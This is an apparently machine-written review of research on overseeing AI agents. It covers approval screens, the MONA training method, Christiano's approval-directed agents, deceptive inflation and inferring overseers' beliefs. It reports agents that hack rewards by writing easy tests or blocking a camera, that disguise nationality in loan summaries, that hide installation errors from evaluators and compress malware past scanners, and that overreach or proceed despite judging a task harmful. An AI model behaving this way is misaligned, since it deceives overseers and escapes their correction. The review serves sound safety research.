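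Such failures can have causes other than bad predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that exactly copied the environment. They tested nine models on four kinds of task, including moving a robot arm and pushing boxes around a grid. With the simulator available, six models had a lower average success rate, one had the same rate, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two percentage points.

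GPT-5 ran a simulation in 21% of tasks and Llama-4-Maverick in nearly all of them, yet Maverick's success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate actions before taking them lowered average performance further. Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues also found that agents often used a simulation to confirm a single idea, when comparing several would have been more useful.

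These tasks measured success rather than safety, and newer models may use simulators better. But a model that recognises a danger doesn't always avoid it. *SEAM* (2026) asked models whether to proceed with harmful tasks and compared their answers with their actions as agents on the same tasks. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, agents went ahead in 16% to 68% of the cases where the same model had answered that it should stop. More reasoning lowered this rate, in one model from 62% to 16%. An enforced check applies the model's judgement even when the agent would have ignored it, which may be why the enforced setting worked better than the optional one.

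### When people approve the action

Many agents ask a person for permission before a high-stakes action. The person then has to predict its consequences, often from a short description of the action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the description matters. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

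They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
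| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information clearly helped. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment contained material from the raw invoices, seemed to help further, but that effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in approvals of unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

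Half the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than most users would see. If only 1% were unsafe and reviewers decided in the same way, those with the best screen would reject about 148 of every 1,000 requests, about 140 of them safe. They would probably start approving requests more readily and so miss more of the unsafe ones.

People may approve an action that goes beyond an agent's task even when it is clearly described. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time, although the screen described each one in plain language. Approval ranged from 21% for a public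 post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some people may have predicted the consequences of the call correctly and welcomed it, so these approvals were not necessarily all forecasting errors.

Another group first wrote standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action separately. Yan assigned some participants to this group non-randomly to even out the numbers, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

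Real users also get tired of answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected people's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved approval requests that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but can run any code the script contains. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged supervision also weakens the attention and skills it requires. If developers then train agents on tired users' approvals, they may reward explanations that discourage scrutiny.

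Asking a reviewer about more actions could therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this in a model of a reviewer who becomes less careful with each request, though it didn't test the effect on real people. A reviewer may not notice the decline. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents, and their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Many ran tests that couldn't have revealed the defect.

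### Why some checks work better than others

Enforced checks improved compliance with written rules both in SafePred's tests and on Zhao and colleagues' workflows, so the favourable and unfavourable results on automatic guardrails conflict less than they seem to. The results differ more clearly on task completion, which rose with SafePred and usually fell in Zhao and colleagues' later study. One possible reason is that SafePred's agent received advice from a different and probably stronger model. Another is that a prompt injection draws an agent away from its task, so resisting the attack also helps it finish, whereas limits on tools and information may rule out the easiest way to complete a workflow.

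Checking an action is also easier when existing records determine its consequence. The consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study are meant to come from a program that tracks which data went into each file, so no language model has to guess what will happen. When they let this program block actions automatically, the number of runs in which an agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

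When part of the record was missing, the program detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86% with a complete record. It also blocked actions it couldn't assess, so the completion rate for harmless runs fell to 77%. The live supervisors in ReplayRCA had an advantage similar to that of a program with complete records, because they could compare a pending refund with the company's policy.

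There may be no record to check for the Python upgrade. None of these experiments followed an agent's actions for weeks to see whether a guardrail had prevented delayed damage. A written rule against changing the system's Python would stop the upgrade without a forecast, but whoever writes the rule has to foresee the danger.

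## Should training reward what the overseer expects or what happens?

A developer who trains an agent on a long task can reward each action for what the overseer expects it to achieve, or wait and reward the results. Rewarding results corrects for an overseer who predicts badly. But it also lets the agent learn any strategy whose results look good, including interfering with how the overseer measures those results. Because of this risk, some researchers prefer to train on the overseer's expectations, even though they are often wrong.

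### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. In his example, a person called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A *goal-directed* agent looks for actions that lead to a good result, whether or not anyone can see why they would. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur would play the best move it could find, and an approval-directed Arthur would play the move that Hugh thinks is best.

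Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them and can't use an insight that Hugh would reject. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, but it won't actively work against him. Christiano also hoped developers could start with a weak AI and a human overseer, then make both more capable in parallel.

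The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating a fatal crossing far lower than an unnecessary detour.

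The main attraction of the idea is that it should discourage the agent from manipulating the overseer. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives an argument for this from the researcher Abram Demski. (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano hoped would produce such agents.) An agent that maximises the ratings it will receive could get them by deceiving or brainwashing the overseer. If the agent instead judges every plan by what the overseer would think of it now, the plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly, so the agent drops it. The essay compares this to someone who is proud of being honest because a person they admire values honesty, and who would spoil that pride by tricking the person into praising their honesty.

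The same essay describes two unsolved problems. First, a capable agent may consider several plans a second, far too many for a person to rate. It therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may be wrong where the overseer would have been right. Second, an overseer can't sensibly rate a plan that depends on concepts they have never heard of.

### How MONA changes the training objective

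In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval and tested it. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets unearned reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step, so this is *single-step* reward hacking.

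In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and later rewards:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

MONA leaves out the sum over later steps and adds a term for the overseer's approval:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

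Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the *non-myopic approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because it counts only the current step. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the Python agent has to write a health check for the computer's services and then get the project to run. The second step earns a reward if the computer passes the check afterwards. The overseer slightly prefers a thorough check but doesn't realise how much a narrow one would miss. With invented numbers, the rewards might be:

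| Health check | Reward for writing it | Average reward for the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Narrow | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the narrow check because it has the higher total. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only 0.9 for the thorough check with 0.8 for the narrow one, so it favours the thorough check. The reward for passing the check affects only what the agent learns to do in the second step. The overseer has to rate the thorough check higher, but it can do so without discovering the trick. If it rated both the same, MONA would favour neither.

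Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a *causal influence diagram*, which has arrows from each decision to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains pass through every later state and reward. In MONA, the chains end with the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to make the overseer too optimistic about the current action, but none to set up a trick for later.

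This result is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A harmful strategy might happen to look good to the overseer at every step. An agent might also have picked up long-term goals that its rewards never encouraged, and choose actions now that commit it to pursuing them later.

MONA also avoids double counting forecasts, because it uses each one only once, to choose the current action. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent stood at the top of a ladder because its training added up forecasts of success from many steps.

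### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which a fixed model scored for being valid and correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. It could cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

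The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using the same feedback. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote easy tests and poor programs. They earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on tests the agents hadn't written. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for passing those tests reinforce the earlier decision to write them.

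Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, that a MONA agent sometimes found a single-step trick instead, writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This brought no advantage in the end, because such programs were long and the reward included a penalty for length.

Another experiment used a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra moves subtract at most 0.5, and blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever there is time to do it.

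The approval in this experiment came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. With it, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Farquhar and colleagues then let the agent count its real rewards over more and more steps, using the approval only for what came after those steps. When the agent counted rewards over enough steps, it learned to block the camera.

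They also added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer with worse foresight. The fully myopic agent then did the task less reliably. But even with a lot of noise, at some longer horizon the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. This is encouraging, though a developer would need to recognise the reward hack to know which horizon avoids it. Random noise is also easier to cope with than a consistent mistake. If an overseer always underestimates delayed breakage, a longer horizon corrects the error only if it is long enough to include the breakage.

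### Learning to imitate the overseer

The camera experiment used approval computed from a policy already known to be good, which no real overseer could supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from learned models. One model estimated the probability that an action came from a run with the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it came from a run with reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

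| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The last column describes the best run with a learned overseer. For the other two columns, Heath used data that Farquhar and colleagues had released instead of repeating those runs. The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it also didn't do the task in about 88% of cases.

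The very short training is the most likely reason. Games last up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps are only about 30 full-length games. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack its reward, so the 0% is weak evidence of safety. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started to block the camera. Most settings also had only one run. A fairer test of the learned overseer would compare it with perfect approval after equally short training.

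Heath's approval method also avoids the problem MONA is supposed to solve. The model that detects reward hacking needs labelled examples of it, and a developer who can label those examples could penalise the behaviour directly, without giving up long-horizon training. Learned approval would be a more demanding test of MONA if the people supplying the labels didn't know about the camera trick.

### How much should the overseer know about the future?

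MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in an experiment on loan decisions. The agent had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In this artificial data, nationality fully determined the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that hid the nationality in the rewritten application. The agent trained with MONA scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

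The researchers then based approval of the agent's rewriting on the result it produced. A frozen model, which training no longer altered, completed the task from the rewritten application, and the quality of its decision determined the approval. Reward hacking across the two steps returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. Separating the agent from its own later rewards was not enough to prevent this, because the approval still depended on an outcome that the agent could influence.

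Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Who or what supplies the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines completing the task personally | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Limited by the overseer's foresight |
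| A better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | May expect a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer completes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent completes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent completes the task for real | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

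They expect that the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

The paper and the blog post are less clear about prediction markets. The paper recommends them as one of several high-effort ways to produce approval, and the blog post also allows them. But the paper also warns that traders might notice the disguised nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that something is wrong. About three months later, the team took the stricter position that a person must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to find out what will happen and then rate the predicted outcome.

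The stricter position follows from the formulas. If a predictor forecasts exactly the rewards the agent will go on to collect, then $r^A$ equals the sum that MONA left out, and the two objectives become the same. In the health-check example, a perfect forecast would give the narrow check a reward of 1.0, and training on that forecast would favour the narrow check again. Improving a forecast of the recorded reward can therefore make training less safe.

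In a related result, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with ideal forecasts finds a policy that earns the most reward possible. In the camera game, that policy blocks the camera. Their experiment avoided this because the approval came from a policy that never blocked the camera.

The conflict is smaller if the market predicts something the overseer cares about. Traders could bet on whether any service will be broken in a month, instead of whether the computer will pass the agent's own check. Somebody would have to settle the bets with evidence the agent can't tamper with. Even so, the overseer might not know why the traders like a plan. When a reader raised this in a comment on the blog post, a member of the team agreed that with a prediction market one could no longer say that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

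### What MONA gives up

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who realized only later that it was brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Ordinary reinforcement learning was safe for Go because the rules define exactly who has won. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy that earns a high reward but baffles the overseer could be a discovery like AlphaGo's move 37, or it could be something harmful that the reward doesn't penalise. MONA discourages both, because the overseer doesn't see what good either would do.

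An agent trained this way can still do more than the overseer could alone. It can work faster than a person, and it can think of a new plan and explain to the overseer why it should work. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval for each action equals the true value of taking it and then continuing as a given expert would, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent picks the best action at each step assuming the expert takes over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is one of the options.

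The proof assumes that the overseer's forecasts are correct. In the first version of the Python example, an overseer that puts the chance of breakage at 2% instead of the true 20% values the upgrade at +8, more than the virtual environment's +6. MONA then trains the agent to choose the upgrade, which is actually worth −10. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the agent to use the virtual environment if the training horizon is long enough to include the breakage and somebody records it. MONA is not designed to correct mistakes the overseer makes about a single action.

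Training might even make the agent look for such mistakes. A reader of the blog post asked whether an agent trained only on a judge's opinion would learn actions that impress the judge but accomplish nothing. A team member replied that if the overseer of an agent booking a restaurant wrongly approves a click on the menu, it can approve going back at the next step and is unlikely to repeat the mistake. The agent would then be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The team member also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. Neither going back nor seeing the immediate result would help much with the Python upgrade, which can be hard to undo and may not break anything for a month.

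Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. If a step is too long, the agent can do serious harm within it, and MONA offers no protection against this. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no longer than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but nobody knows how short that is for a very capable agent.

### Foresight or hindsight?

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, because hindsight training (RLHS) largely stopped their chatbots from misleading customers in the shopping experiment. Farquhar and colleagues regard such sycophancy as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't address. They argue that for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and find other ways to stop single-step hacks.

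The methods have different weaknesses, as three of the examples show:

| Behaviour | Training on expectations | Training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely says that a television has an 8K screen | Favours the lie if the customer believes it | Penalises the lie once the customer finds out |
| An agent writes a narrow health check that the computer later passes | Favours it only if the overseer prefers the narrow check | Favours it if the higher later reward outweighs the lower rating |
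| An agent upgrades Python and breaks a service a month later | Favours the upgrade if the overseer doesn't expect the breakage | Penalises the upgrade if the evaluation comes late enough |

Outcomes are the better guide in the first and third cases because the agent can't change the evidence. The chatbot can't affect whether the television has an 8K screen. If it could edit the product descriptions that the simulator relied on, hindsight feedback would reward it for doing so. In the second case the agent creates the evidence, so waiting longer doesn't help.

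Neither study tested the other's method on its own tasks. The closest to a direct comparison is the loan experiment with the frozen model, which Farquhar and colleagues present as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. The rewarded outcome in that experiment was misleading, because the agent had to use nationality to get the highest score. In the shop, the outcome was what the customer actually wanted. The results are therefore compatible, and a developer choosing between the methods would need to know which situation a task resembles more.

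### Is the cost worth paying yet?

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than agents from ordinary reinforcement learning, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. A company that trusts its measurements will conclude that MONA makes its product worse. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so that advice is now less certain.

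Some researchers doubt that the loss of performance will be worthwhile even for the first AI systems that greatly speed up safety research. They expect people will be able to notice most of the reward hacking in such systems. Developers could then get more safety for the same loss of performance by using weaker models where possible, or by restricting and monitoring what the models do.

The MONA team replies that people may see the damage without recognising its cause. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs fail months later, everyone may assume that such bugs are normal. A company that also trained an agent with MONA could compare the two and find that the MONA agent's code causes fewer failures. The team also expects a first attempt at MONA to go badly, because producing good approval takes practice. Waiting until the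 problem is obvious would therefore be risky.

The case for MONA may be stronger where the reward includes a monitor's verdict. Farquhar and colleagues worry that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. In their example, an agent discovers it can make money with ransomware and learns to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Their own evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In one loan experiment, they meant to penalise the agent for mentioning nationality but accidentally rewarded it, and the agent disguised the nationality anyway. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So a penalty doesn't seem to have caused the disguise, although the later reward for correct decisions still encouraged the agent to pass the information on.

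### Can people judge a powerful system's plans at all?

Approval-based training assumes that overseers can tell, at least roughly, which actions will turn out well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, denies this for systems much smarter than people. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he argues that such a system will consider options people don't think of, and that its actions will have effects in a world people only partly understand. He concludes that a person can't tell from inspecting a proposed action whether its consequences will be good.

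In a revised version of the essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. They could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He thinks the plans people would most need a powerful AI for would be like this. If people could foresee all the effects of such a plan, he argues, the AI would be too weak to be much use.

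The MONA paper accepts part of this. A medieval overseer would see no reason to approve the air conditioner, so an agent trained with MONA would have no incentive to build one. That loses a useful invention but does no harm. The dangerous case is a plan that the overseer believes it understands and wrongly approves. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such a plan over several steps, but a single harmful action that looks good will still earn approval.

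Yudkowsky's argument also counts against training on outcomes. If an action kills the people who are supposed to evaluate it, nobody can learn from the result and try again. He adds that a reward based on what people observe afterwards is unreliable, since a system can earn it by deceiving them. He therefore doesn't think developers could solve the problem by replacing the overseer's predictions with real results.

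The usual reply is that judging a plan can be much easier than inventing it. Both MONA and Christiano's proposal to improve the overseer along with the agent rely on this. In the test-writing experiment, the overseer only had to decide whether each test was valid and correct, and the agent's programs still improved. But an overseer can work out the right answer to a test for a small program on the spot. Judging whether a research plan will succeed is harder, and in Wen and colleagues' study, the researchers' majority verdicts were no better than coin flips. If an overseer is that unreliable, MONA would train an agent to propose research that sounds promising, and nothing in the training would reveal that it doesn't work.

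## Can feedback be corrected for what the overseer wrongly believed?

A developer who doesn't trust an overseer's predictions may still trust its values. The developer could then keep the overseer's ratings but treat each one as a judgement of what the overseer thought would happen.

Suppose an overseer rates the Python upgrade at +6, and its other ratings show that it values a running project at +10. If the overseer also reports that it put the chance of breakage at 4%, the developer can solve $10+0.04w=6$ to find the value it places on breakage, $w=-100$. With the true chance of 20%, the corrected rating is $10-0.2\times100=-10$, so the developer should treat the feedback as a rejection of the upgrade.

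Without the 4% figure, the rating could equally have come from an overseer that expected a 20% chance of breakage and valued it at only −20. In that case, the corrected score would still be +6.

### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied evaluators who see only some of what an AI did and have to guess the rest. Let $s$ be the full sequence of events, $o$ the part that the evaluator sees, and $G(s)$ the true return, meaning the total reward. If $B(s'\mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a possible sequence $s'$, the return appears to be

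$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the policy with the highest *apparent* return. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.)

In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The installation may fail, and the agent can suppress the error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

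Suppose the installation works half the time (all numbers here are invented). Success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −10 because it is harder to fix. The table compares two evaluators who see a log that doesn't mention CUDA. One puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and the other puts it at 80%.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, trusting evaluator (20%) | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator (80%) |
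|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Installs and shows errors | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | +4 | +1 |

The trusting evaluator scores a silent log at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors gets a better score whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%.

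Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. An evaluator who is too suspicious can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, where an agent accepts a real loss to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent may produce long logs the user doesn't want because the user would otherwise assume it had skipped an installation. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if one policy has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return, and another has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, the first must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

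### From a hidden past to an unknown future

Unlike the evaluator of the CUDA installation, who is wrong about something that has already happened, the overseer of the Python upgrade is wrong about the future. Liang and colleagues argue that either kind of uncertainty can make RLHF go wrong. The formula for apparent return also covers both. If the sequence $s$ continues beyond the moment of rating, the later events count as unobserved, and $B$ includes the overseer's predictions of them. Standard training then favours actions whose damage the overseer doesn't foresee, just as it favours hiding errors.

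The remedies differ more. A complete log would expose the failed installation, but no log can show a service breaking next month.

In Marklund and Van Roy's model, described earlier, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus an estimate of what will follow. They show that a learner can recover the person's goals by fitting the rewards and the estimate together, even if the estimate is wrong. With enough varied clips, the learner can separate the two because the estimate depends only on where a clip ends, while the rewards depend on what happens along the way.

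They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top-right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through the outer walls, while the other believed it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two therefore chose differently between clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out.

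For the Python upgrade, some clips would have to show a broken service for the learner to find out how bad the overseer considers that outcome. The method also assumes that the overseer always makes the same estimate from the same state. If the agent's reassurances make the overseer more optimistic, the learner has to include those reassurances in its description of the state.

Developers can also choose a type of feedback that the false belief doesn't affect. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that people need to understand how the world responds to actions when they demonstrate a task, but not when they compare two finished runs. Comparing runs helps only if they are long enough to include the harm.

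### When knowing the beliefs is enough

Even a learner that knows exactly what an evaluator believed may be unable to work out the evaluator's values. In the CUDA example, the trusting evaluator rates a silent log at −2. If $h$ is the value of a hidden failure and $k$ the value of skipping the installation, the learner knows only that

$$0.2h+0.8k=-2$$

The true values, $h=-10$ and $k=0$, fit this equation. So do $h=+6$ and $k=-4$, which would make a hidden failure desirable. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the return function the *ambiguity*.

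A second rating, made with a different belief, can remove the ambiguity. Suppose somebody warns the evaluator that this agent often hides errors. The evaluator now puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80% and rates the silent log at −8. Only the true values fit both this rating and the first one.

Lang and colleagues tested such corrections in four small simulated cases. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the learner still hid the errors.

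#### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré apply the same idea to beliefs about features, such as "the code is simple" or "the code has a security hole". Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a run, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator values it. Then

$$\text{true return}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i,\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

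If the learner knows the features and both sets of strengths, it can look for values $R_i$ that explain the ratings. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if every set of values that explains the ratings gives each possible run the same true return. This holds whenever each run's true features can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the rated examples.

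One of their examples concerns a child, Alice, who rates four stories:

| Features Alice believes the story has | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking and a moral lesson | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson | 1 |
| Scariness and a moral lesson | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling (strength 3) and moral lessons (strength 2) | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings show that she values non-linear storytelling at +2 and moral lessons at −1. Given those values, the other two ratings show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at +1. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she will like any story, as long as only these features matter to her.

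In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which contains a security hole that the evaluator doesn't notice. Since the evaluator never believes that a hole is present, the ratings don't show how bad one would be, and even a reward function that favours security holes fits them perfectly. Adding one piece of code with a hole that the evaluator does notice makes the model complete, even if the evaluator still misses the first hole, as long as the learner knows that the evaluator misses it.

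The same problem arises when an overseer never expects an upgrade to break anything. One example in which the overseer does expect an upgrade to break something could resolve the problem.

In practice, nobody has a full list of the features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model also works if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true belief model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the concepts people use. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this with real evaluators.

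### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Sometimes a learner can infer a person's mistaken beliefs without asking. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally given how they think the world works. Their method takes a person's actions on tasks with known goals and finds the rules of the world under which those actions would make the most sense. It can then use these imagined rules to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

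In a simulated grid world, standard methods learned the wrong rewards from a person with false beliefs about how movement worked, while the new method recovered accurate ones. Learning the rewards and the false beliefs at the same time did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

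Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used this inference to work out where each player was trying to go and chose controls that would take the craft there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

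This is good evidence that a model of someone's false beliefs can be useful. But the players' goal was always to land safely at the marked site, so the experiment with people didn't test whether the method can discover unknown values. The model of their beliefs also had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than a model of an administrator's beliefs about a computer would need.

Even when a person's goals are known, a learner can't always infer their beliefs. If it observes the person doing only one task, it could conclude that they expect every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several tasks and by assuming that people's beliefs are fairly close to reality. That assumption is risky for an overseer whose predictions are badly wrong.

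An overseer usually gives ratings instead of doing the task. Dandekar and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that uses a person's preferences to infer both the reward function and the person's beliefs about how the world works.

### How accurate must the belief model be?

Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But how small the errors must be depends on the ratings. In the CUDA example, suppose the trusting evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, but the learner thinks the evaluator put it at 25%. If the learner's other rating comes from an evaluator who put the chance at 80%, it infers that a hidden failure is worth −10.2, close to the true −10. If the other evaluator instead put the chance at 30% and rated the silent log at −3, the same mistake leads the learner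 to infer −17.

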